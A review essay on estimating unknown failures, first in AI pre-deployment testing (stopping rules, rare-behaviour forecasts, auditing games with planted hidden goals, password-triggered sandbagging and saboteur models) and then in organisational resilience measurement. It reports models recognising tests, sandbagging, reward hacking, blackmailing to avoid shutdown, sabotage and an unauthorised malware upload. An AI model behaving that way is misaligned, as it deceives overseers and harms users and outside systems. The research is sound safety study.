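*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Good–Turing idea for a developer who has to decide when to stop testing. A developer who checks the estimate after every session, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. To guard against this, the method tracks the stake of an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new failure is below some threshold, say 10%. As long as the chance is really above 10%, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Testing can stop once the stake has grown 20-fold.

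They tried it on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified failures that they grouped into 538 kinds. They ran 1,000 trials, each drawing sessions at random from this pool. The bound held throughout in 97.3% of the trials, slightly above the guaranteed 95%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. That chance was only about 15% before any testing, so thousands of sessions had reduced it by perhaps a third. Progress was slow because most kinds of failure were rare, and testing takes many sessions to find rare kinds.

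Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took a different approach, which uses more information from each prompt. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it, and testers can measure that probability. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the probability of the bad output for each of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
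3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are (the highest of 1,000, the second highest, and so on) and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among 10,000 or 90,000 prompts.

Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line. To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a log scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been far larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

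A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 50 can still be better than seeing no failures and assuming there are none. The larger limitation is that the method cannot predict a behaviour nobody has written a test for. It can predict that a model which has refused 1,000 requests for a chemical recipe will probably not refuse all of 90,000, but only if somebody thought to test such requests. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't.

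OpenAI has gone furthest in comparing forecasts with what real users later encountered. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write it instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies and compared these rates with those after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions after the model's release but before looking at the results.

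When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts, on the categories where both were available. It did less well against the assumption that nothing would change, and for GPT-5.4 its forecasts were no better overall than repeating the previous model's rates. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

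Calculator hacking is also the one case that bears directly on unspecified surprises. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, when nobody had listed it as a behaviour to test for, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before release. They ran this test after they knew what to look for, and they describe the evidence as limited. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit of real conversations found none. Predictions about unlisted behaviours are rarely checked against real use in this field. However, the prediction would also have appeared correct if a new behaviour had exceeded that rate but the audit could not recognize it.

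### Where the estimates fail

All these methods assume that the future resembles the tests. Suppose the invented red team tried its agent on programming and customer service but never on payments, and after release 10% of sessions involve payments. If half of those sessions go wrong in some new way, the chance of a new failure in a session is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, more than three times the estimated 2%. The 1,000 test sessions could not have revealed this. Li and colleagues can correct for tasks that testers tried too rarely by giving those sessions more weight, but only if the testers know how underrepresented the tasks were. They can't correct for a task the testers never tried, because it has no sessions to weight.

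The Good–Turing figure depends on whose behaviour the sample represents. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that when a fuzzer generates the inputs, the figure is the chance that the *fuzzer* will hit something new. A bug on the sign-in screen affects far more people than one in an obscure menu, but a fuzzer may find them equally often. Red teams choose unusual prompts on purpose, so their figure is the chance that another attack by the same team will find something new. It may be much higher or lower than the chance for an ordinary user or a more patient criminal.

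The system under test may also be able to tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a perfectly representative set of tasks will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

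Another problem arises when companies change a model because of what the tests found. Suppose a fault on the sign-in screen stops 30% of users. Testers will report it many times, so it adds nothing to the count of failures seen once. When engineers fix it, those users reach parts of the product that nobody has reached before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound covers such hidden faults, because they cannot affect more people than the fault that hides them. But in this case that limit is 30%, while the estimate could be close to zero. Their estimate is only meant for the product in its current state, so a company that fixes faults after testing would have to sample again.

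Shared blind spots make the two-team method in particular underestimate the total. If both teams start from the same published attacks, their overlap might be 24 kinds instead of 12, and the estimated total would fall from 100 to 50, just above the 46 they had found. If 200 kinds of failure exist but half appear only in conversations that last for days, which neither team tries, the teams could still get the original 40, 30 and 12 and conclude that there are 100. Two automated red teams built on the same language model seem especially likely to share blind spots.

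Finally, every estimate depends on what counts as a kind. This is the difficulty with hazard lists again, where a vague enough entry covers everything. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) used the Good–Turing estimator on data from motion sensors that people wear, and found that the untested share can grow sharply as the categories become more realistic. The invented red team can get almost any answer it likes from the same work. Assume its 1,000 sessions contained 200 failures in all:

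| What the team does | Kinds found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next session is new | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as before | 60 | 20 | 10 | 2% | 80 |
| Repeats each one-off failure once | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 60 |
| Sorts all failures under five broad headings | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| Treats every failure as its own kind | 200 | 200 | 0 | 20% | about 20,000 |

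The second row is the most worrying because it looks like good practice. Any careful tester repeats an attack to confirm that it works, and if the repeats go into the count, the estimate of what is left falls to zero. (The last figure uses a variant of Chao's formula for samples in which nothing appears twice.)

A failure that fits no category may not be counted, since a judge looking for leaked passwords and deleted files can miss something stranger. The estimates also ignore severity. A 2% chance of a new failure could mean a 2% chance of a badly formatted answer. Li and colleagues also note that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

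### The charge of theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent cases of AI red-teaming and found no clear agreement on what the term meant or what role the practice could play in regulation. They think red-teaming can be valuable, but they also think presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

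*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, accepts that some scepticism about red-teaming is healthy and responds from experience. It argues for attacking whole products as a real adversary would, instead of only scoring a model's answers. This is a good reply to the complaint that red-teaming is unrealistic, but a long record of finding flaws cannot show how many remain undiscovered. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) largely agrees with the critics. It argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models and that red-teaming is a small part of the toolkit companies need.

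Kaur offers a more useful defence, which is that whether a test is theatre depends on the claim someone makes from it. "We ran 3,000 independent trials of this kind and saw no failures, so the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000" is a modest, sound claim. "Extensive red-teaming found no serious problems" could describe the same work, but nobody can check it. To make a claim about breadth checkable, a company would have to publish the number of sessions, where the tasks came from, how it decided that two failures were of the same kind, how many kinds it saw exactly once, and what it changed afterwards. Outsiders could then count the new kinds of failure in the first months of use and compare that with the estimate.

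## Can testers find a flaw they were not told about?

In a blind test of the testers, somebody plants a flaw without telling them, then records whether they find it and how long they take. Software engineers call this error seeding or fault seeding, and the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed it in 1972.

Suppose engineers plant 20 faults in a program. The testers find 15 of them, plus 30 faults that nobody planted. If the testers are equally good at finding both sorts, those 30 are also three-quarters of the total, so the number of natural faults is about

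$$\hat N = n \times \frac{S}{s} = 30 \times \frac{20}{15} = 40$$

Here S is the number of planted faults, s is how many of those the testers found, and n is how many natural faults they found. About 10 natural faults are left. The method is capture–recapture again, with planted faults in place of tagged animals.

Twenty faults is a small sample. Finding 15 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91% for the true success rate, which puts the total between roughly 33 and 59.

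The bigger worry is that the formula assumes the planted faults are representative of actual ones. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) states that success with planted faults measures the testing as a whole only if this is true. If the natural faults are subtler and the testers find only 30% of them, the 30 they found came from a total of 100, so 70 are left instead of 10, even though the test results would be exactly the same.

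### Hidden goals in language models

With language models, researchers usually plant one flaw in each model through extra training, then count how many auditors or attempts find it. Marks and colleagues proposed these "auditing games" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from whatever graded it instead of doing what people wanted (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. One technique from that work is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it in another role.

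People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. An agent found the same hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning, and an outside auditor may have neither. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

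Two more of the company's agents give a rough idea of how much it helps to know what to look for. One received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test told models with the behaviour from models without it. The other received no description and searched broadly. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read. The tasks differed, so the comparison between 88% and 70% is only suggestive.

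### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, which counted as a success if any of them was correct. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI to write many fragments of text, which the model then continued outside the chat format.

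The way a flaw was trained into a model affected the agent's success about as much as the agent's tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing.

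The agent sometimes did worse with more information. When it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success fell to 30.9%. It noticed models that defer to users' mistakes more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but noticed models that are excessively concerned about animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60). Agents with the transcripts asked the models fewer questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. This is a known risk with lists, because they draw attention to what is on them.

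The scoring is also generous. An agent that had memorized the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random without looking at the model and include the right one 71% of the time, a higher success rate than the best tool's. AuditBench can therefore measure a search for something unspecified only if the agents do not know the list.

However, auditors may have missed some flaws because the models barely showed them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and kept only the seven that clearly showed their stated behaviour.

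### Sound models that look guilty

Interpreting a success rate also requires knowing how often testers report flaws in sound models. The original auditing game included no sound models, and AuditBench does not penalize wrong guesses.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether one team could detect sandbagging in models prepared by another. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The first team prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a secret password. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, first without training the models and then with permission to train them.

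| Model | What it really was | Testers' confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

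After 160 person-hours in phase one, the testers had classified only Oak correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. They would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied on probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but they did not trust the probes enough.

The testers had another 80 person-hours in phase two. Training Cedar on a single correct answer brought back its hidden ability, and the testers caught it. They ran out of time to try this on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks, where later analysis suggested it would have led them to the right conclusions. But the same training improved some of the sound models too, so some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

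Testing went much better in a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two sound ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

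On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for the other two models, the agent left this evidence out when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Both games are small, so catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing two sound models out of two with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Much of the difference between the results probably arose because Taylor and colleagues' red team tried hard to fool the testers, whereas Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide. In both games, the testers also knew what kind of flaw to look for and only had to work out which models had it. That is easier than finding an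 unknown kind of flaw in a model that may have none.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The best argument for planting flaws is that somebody knows what the testers should find, so the flaws they miss can be counted directly. Statistical estimates of unseen failures have to be based on what the testers found. A planted flaw also only has to surprise the testers. If the planter's experience differs from theirs, the test can come fairly close to an unspecified surprise.

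The main objection is that designers can plant only flaws they can imagine, and anyone who can describe a flaw well enough to plant it could probably test for it directly. AuditBench has this limit too, since its 14 behaviours were specified in advance. This is a good reason to distrust high scores, but low scores are harder to dismiss, because a team that misses flaws other people have thought of is unlikely to find flaws nobody has thought of, unless the designers hid the planted ones unusually well.

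Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones for reasons unrelated to testers' imagination. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training may produce sandbagging that is harder to detect than the accidental kind. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so their planted flaws could instead be easier to find than flaws that emerge more diffusely.

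Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give some evidence that a fixed adjustment can't correct for this. They planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in a model that answered medical questions, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. Using different training methods, they made 163 versions that all showed their bias reliably, then had an AI auditor investigate each one. The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Among models with the racial bias, a tool that reads internal activity detected more of the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it detected less in those that had kept more of their general chat quality (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that making a planted flaw more realistic can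 either raise or lower the score.

Kane and colleagues tested a method on both planted and natural flaws. They train a model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of its parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it should learn it faster. In five pairs of models, ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the flawed model from the sound one, but the new method succeeded.

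They then used it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. With 5% of its adjustable parameters free to change, the model scored 64% as high for this behaviour as it did with all of them free. For two behaviours it was not known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. So the method carried over from planted flaws to a natural one. But it requires examples of the behaviour, so somebody must already suspect the flaw. Kane and colleagues also did not establish how often the method misses flaws or raises false alarms.

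### Flaws in released models

Auditors have found many flaws that nobody planted. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to draw out more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, including Qwen's false claims about running code. Anthropic's broad-searching agent found the "spiritual bliss" state, in which Claude 4 models drifted into spiritual talk. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the audit of Claude 4 during its training also found agentic misalignment. In experiments on this problem, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four more failures in advanced models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

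These finds show that auditors can discover natural flaws, but their success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws they missed. People notice a missed flaw only when something goes wrong later.

In a 2026 hacking exercise before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access because of a configuration error. The model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company already knew of this kind of flaw, having seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. But its tests did not include a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

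The same company's auditors had identified all five models in the sabotage game, whose results came out in January. That game tested for overt sabotage, so its score did not predict whether they would catch recklessness in a misconfigured exercise, and one miss is little evidence of the overall detection rate. But this flaw was not deeply hidden, since Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs when Anthropic built an exercise resembling the incident.

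## What do resilience engineers measure, and does it predict anything?

Red-teaming and planted flaws help show how well people catch a failure before it does harm. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the 2000s, assumes that some failures will get through. Its practitioners want to know how well an organization adjusts when that happens.

Resilience engineers' central claim is that safety lies in the ability to adjust as well as in the absence of accidents. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation* (2010), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. If a plant has gone ten years without an accident, its accident record can't show whether it is good at adjusting or has never met anything difficult.

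Hollnagel also argues that a resilient organization must be safe, because nothing can go right and wrong at the same time, so more successes mean fewer failures. That is true if the number of activities stays the same, but it treats all failures as equal, and CrowdStrike's four good updates did not make up for its bad one.

### The Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid (originally the Resilience Analysis Grid) is a set of questions about four abilities. He later called the abilities "potentials" because, in his view, an organization can have only the potential to perform resiliently.

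| Potential | Meaning | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Knowing what to do when something happens, and being able to do it | How complete is the list of events the organization is ready for? How fast can it respond, and for how long? |
| Monitor | Noticing changes that could soon affect the work | How do people choose their indicators, and how do they know the indicators are valid? |
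| Learn | Drawing the right lessons from experience | Do people study successes as well as failures? Do they do it all the time or only after an accident? |
| Anticipate | Considering what may happen further ahead | What picture of the future do managers use? How many years ahead do they look? |

An assessment has four steps:

1. Rewrite the questions to suit the organization. Hollnagel's *Safety-II in Practice* (2018) warns that they are not for use off the shelf. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation and nuclear safety regulator, turned them into questions that staff can ask themselves, such as how they make sure that operations are not drifting from expected performance.
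2. Ask people who know the work to rate each ability as excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient or missing. They should rate how the organization normally works and ignore how badly its latest accident turned out.
3. Plot the ratings on a radar chart, with one spoke for each question, so that weak points show up as dents.
4. Decide what to improve. The right balance depends on the work, since a fire brigade needs to respond well more than it needs to think about the distant future.

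Suppose the staff of an invented hospital ward rate it like this:

| Potential | What staff report | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | They have plans for cardiac arrest, fire and power cuts, and rehearse them twice a year | Excellent |
| Monitor | They check patients' vital signs every four hours, but nobody tracks how stretched the nurses are | Acceptable |
| Learn | They review every serious error but never a night that went well | Acceptable |
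| Anticipate | Managers plan the rota a month ahead and look no further | Deficient |

The profile gives the ward manager some sensible things to work on. But suppose that one night the electronic prescribing system starts to show doses ten times too high. The ward has no plan for a system that seems to work but gives wrong numbers, so the rehearsals behind its excellent rating don't help much. The outcome depends more on whether a nurse questions a dose and whether a pharmacist answers the phone at 3 a.m., and nobody rated either. Better questions would have covered both, but someone would have had to think to ask them beforehand.

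People may also find it easier to assess a list than an ability to improvise. For a master's thesis, *The Resilience Analysis Grid in Healthcare*, Dirkx (2025) asked healthcare staff whether they could answer the original questions. Only one of the ten questions on responding had a statistically clear majority who said they could answer it. That question was about which events the organization has a prepared response for. The sample was tiny, with 18 people rating at least one question and 11 finishing. Seven others got in touch to say they had given up because the questions were too hard to understand.

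*Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness* reports a different difficulty. Nuclear plant staff believed that written procedures could handle any anomaly, and they were reluctant to rely on resilient behaviour. The researchers got round this by asking about a class of anomalies that could lead to a severe accident, but that moved the assessment back towards threats that somebody had already named.

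### How a unit behaves as its capacity runs out

David Woods, another founder of the field, studies how organizations perform near the limits of their capacity. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, an ability to stretch beyond those limits when something unexpected happens.

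Two hospital wards might both give every medicine on time when they have 20 patients, so records from ordinary days would not distinguish them. With 28 patients, the staff of one ward lose track of who has had what. On the other ward, the nurse in charge borrows two nurses from another floor once there are 23 patients, and the staff postpone their paperwork. They still give every urgent medicine on time when there are 28 patients.

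People do most of the stretching. The Surfing Complexity blog post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) points out that a system's designers did not prepare it for a new kind of trouble, so operators have to improvise and change the system as they go. If they do this well, the whole system keeps working.

Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation, which compares the room for manoeuvre a unit still has with what it will need for current and coming demands. He offers this as a definition and not as a ready-made scale, but an observer on a ward could record at least three things that bear on it:

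- **How close the ward runs to saturation.** The observer could count the hours each week in which no nurse is free to deal with an emergency.
- **How fast help arrives.** This includes how long staff wait before they ask, because a ward that calls for help only once it is overwhelmed has called too late.
- **What staff drop under load.** Postponing paperwork is fairly harmless. If nurses stop double-checking doses, the ward may appear to be coping while it becomes more dangerous.

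An observer needs more than one of these measures. Just before the Iberian blackout, a measure of Spain's unused shunt reactors would have shown a comfortable reserve, but operators could not connect them fast enough. Woods calls this decompensation, a kind of failure in which responses run out or come too slowly as the trouble spreads.

He describes two other ways in which units break down. People may stick to an outdated approach after the evidence has turned against it, as NASA did before the loss of *Columbia*. Or groups may work at cross-purposes, each doing what makes sense locally. For example, a ward can protect itself by refusing new patients, who then wait in the emergency department and use up its capacity. Someone who measured only the ward would conclude that it was managing its load well.

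These measures are practical because small surprises happen often, so researchers can collect data without waiting for a disaster. Woods describes companies that run large websites and treat each small failure as a chance to see how well staff recognize an anomaly, coordinate and stop it from spreading. They study the failure afterwards without assigning blame and expect the next one to be different.

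Woods's evidence, however, consists of case studies of organizations that adapted to surprises or failed. These cases help researchers decide what to observe, but they do not test whether observations recorded beforehand could have predicted the result. It is also unclear how closely small surprises resemble large ones. A team may handle single outages quickly because the same two experts always help, but a large event could require those experts in ten places at once.

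### What "validated" has meant

Other researchers have tried to measure resilience with standard questionnaires. The Benchmark Resilience Tool, developed in New Zealand, contains 53 questions about behaviour and perceptions that affect how an organization plans for, responds to and recovers from a crisis. In *Measuring and comparing organisational resilience in Auckland*, Stephenson, Vargo and Seville say demand for such a tool comes partly from managers who struggle to show the value of emergency planning when it competes with activities whose profits they can count.

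The tool's developers tested it on a random sample of 68 organizations in the Auckland region. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, they found two groups, which they called planning and adaptive capacity. These resemble preparing for listed events and coping with unlisted ones, but the analysis shows only that organizations that rated themselves highly on some of the adaptive questions tended to do so on the others.

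Whitman, Kachali and colleagues (2013), in *Short-form version of the Benchmark Resilience Tool (BRT-53)*, then cut the questionnaire to 13 questions. They concluded that the short version was valid because its scores closely matched those of the long one, and they recommended it over the original. People are more likely to complete a shorter survey, but one whose scores closely match the original's can only predict as well as the original does.

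Attempts to validate the grid have been similar. *Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020) describes a pilot in which middle managers at an Australian road transport company rated their own organization. It concluded that measuring the four potentials was possible and gave an effective snapshot, a finding about whether the survey can be done.

*Assessing resilience potentials in management of occupational safety and health in hospitals* (Afonso-Fernandes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026) adapted the grid to cover how hospitals protect their own staff. Over three rounds, 19 experts rated the importance of each question, which left 47 questions. Then 404 staff at three Portuguese hospitals answered them. Factor analysis sorted the questions into four groups that matched Hollnagel's four potentials, and answers within each group were consistent. A second analysis confirmed the structure, but it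 used the same 404 people, so it was not an independent check.

The researchers removed 18 questions that correlated too weakly with the rest or fitted more than one group. One of the most relevant to surprises was among them. It asked whether the hospital was taking action to improve its response to emergencies or unexpected events. Factor analysis tends to keep questions that fit neatly with others, and a question about coping with the unexpected could easily be removed because it draws on several abilities at once.

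The hospitals' average scores, out of 5, were fairly close:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Monitor | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Learn | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Anticipate | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Enough resources to work safely under pressure (one of the questions on responding) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The last row is probably the most useful, because it is close to what Woods means by saturation and was the lowest score for responding at all three hospitals. It is harder to say whether Hospital B really learns better. About 64% of its respondents had worked there for more than 15 years, compared with about 20% at Hospital A, so the scores may partly reflect who answered. The study did not compare the scores with anything that later happened at the hospitals.

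Glazer-Bear and colleagues (2025), who were developing another questionnaire, still described rigorous quantitative tools for organizational resilience as scarce. Expert panels and factor analysis can show that a questionnaire is sensible and coherent, but showing that it predicts anything requires comparing its scores with later outcomes.

### Scales checked against later harm

High-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, do dangerous work with very few errors. In case studies, researchers credit their success to five habits, together called "collective mindfulness": worrying about failure, resisting simple explanations, paying attention to current operations, building the ability to recover from errors, and letting the person with the most relevant expertise decide in a crisis, whatever their rank.

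*The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) turns these habits into nine statements that nurses rate from 1 to 7. One is about discussing what to look out for when handing over to the next nurse, and another is about pooling expertise quickly when a patient is in crisis. Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 American hospitals. For 94 of the units, they also obtained the number of medication errors and patient falls reported over the next six months.

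Units with higher scores reported less harm. In Vogus and Sutcliffe's model, which adjusts for factors such as staffing and unit type, a unit scoring one point higher would have about 49% fewer reported medication errors and 47% fewer falls. A full point is a big difference, though, since the standard deviation in a closely related sample of units was 0.35 points. A 0.35-point difference corresponds to about 21% fewer errors and 20% fewer falls.

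Even that may be too high. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (2007), by the same researchers, analysed a related sample of 78 units from the same hospital system over the same period. It also adjusted for the number of beds, and the estimated effect on medication errors was half as large (a coefficient of −0.34 instead of −0.68). Larger units tended to have lower scores and more reported errors, so size may explain part of the original result. This is not certain, because the two studies also selected units differently.

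The follow-up also found that high scores were associated with fewer errors mostly on units where nurses trusted their manager, or where most patients followed care pathways (standard plans of treatment). An assessor would therefore need to know about these conditions, as well as the nine answers, to interpret a unit's score.

Reported errors are a poor measure of actual errors, because a careful unit may report more of them. Earlier research found that reporting systems captured only 5–15% of medication errors. In both analyses, units whose managers were more trusted reported more errors after adjustment, plausibly because their nurses felt safer doing so. Vogus and Sutcliffe respond that units with many reports also got worse safety ratings from their own managers, so the reports probably reflect real harm to some extent. The evidence on falls is also mixed. Other researchers who translated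 the scale into German, French and Italian found the link with medication errors but not with falls.

### Whether climate predicts injuries or injuries shape climate

A larger literature covers safety climate, employees' shared perceptions of their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices. Many studies have found fewer injuries where the climate is better, but researchers often compared a climate survey with injuries that had already happened. Seeing a colleague get hurt may lower employees' opinion of their employer's safety practices, so the survey may partly reflect past accidents.

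In a meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated how well a group's safety climate score predicts later injuries from how well injuries predict later climate scores. The first correlation was −0.24 across 11 samples, and the second was −0.29 across ten. They considered the difference very small and concluded that the influence probably runs both ways. A correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in injuries. Some of that may come from lasting hazards, because a dangerous site is likely to have injuries both before and after the survey.

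The correlation between climate scores and injuries varied a lot between settings, with a plausible range from −0.65 to +0.18. It also became weaker the longer researchers counted injuries after the survey. The samples covered about nine months on average, whereas a damaging surprise might come years later. Only two small samples were limited to injuries serious enough that American employers must record them, and the correlation in those was −0.08. That is too little data to show that climate matters less for serious injuries, but it also doesn't support assuming that climate scores predict disasters.

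One part of climate, employees' perception of management's commitment to safety, did better. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and it was the only part whose range across settings excluded zero. If an organization can ask about only one thing, this is a reasonable choice.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer with records of spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey. The most consistent predictor was agreement that the site did routine housekeeping well. Sites with higher agreement tended to have fewer of the more serious environmental incidents, such as spills, the next year (a correlation of −0.42).

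The question that sounds most like resilience asked whether operators could take corrective action, including shutting down, if safety devices failed. It was a much worse predictor, and its correlations with environmental incidents were all between −0.06 and +0.06. The authority to shut down could still be useful, since it may matter mainly in severe accidents. Payne and colleagues had to leave out incidents in the highest category, which included property damage above $150,000, because they were so rare.

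Some of their positive results may also be luck. Of the 96 correlations they calculated for environmental incidents, seven were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about five. All seven pointed in the expected direction and came from three questions, so they are probably not all noise, but the finding needs to be repeated at another company.

### Familiar harms and surprises

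Researchers could count medication errors, falls, injuries and spills because hospitals and factories already had systems for reporting these familiar harms. Some of the incidents may have happened in ways nobody had listed, but none of these studies separated those from the rest. The evidence on prediction therefore concerns familiar harms, mostly within about a year.

The scale could plausibly predict how units handle surprises too, since nurses who know each other's skills and talk about what might go wrong should be better placed when something strange happens. But an organization can reduce routine errors by following procedures closely, which may be part of why care pathways helped. Procedures are least useful in events nobody planned for. Hospitals could test whether the scale extends to surprises with incident reports they already have. Someone who had not seen the scores would sort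 the incidents by whether the unit had a procedure for them, and researchers would check whether the scale predicted both kinds.

Resilience engineers object to some tests of this sort. An early book chapter on the grid, *RAG*, argues that resilience is something a system does rather than something it has, so counting accidents cannot measure it. Hollnagel adds that no single or simple measurement can represent resilience, so the grid produces a profile. He wrote in slides from 2010 that a system lacking any of the four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at others.

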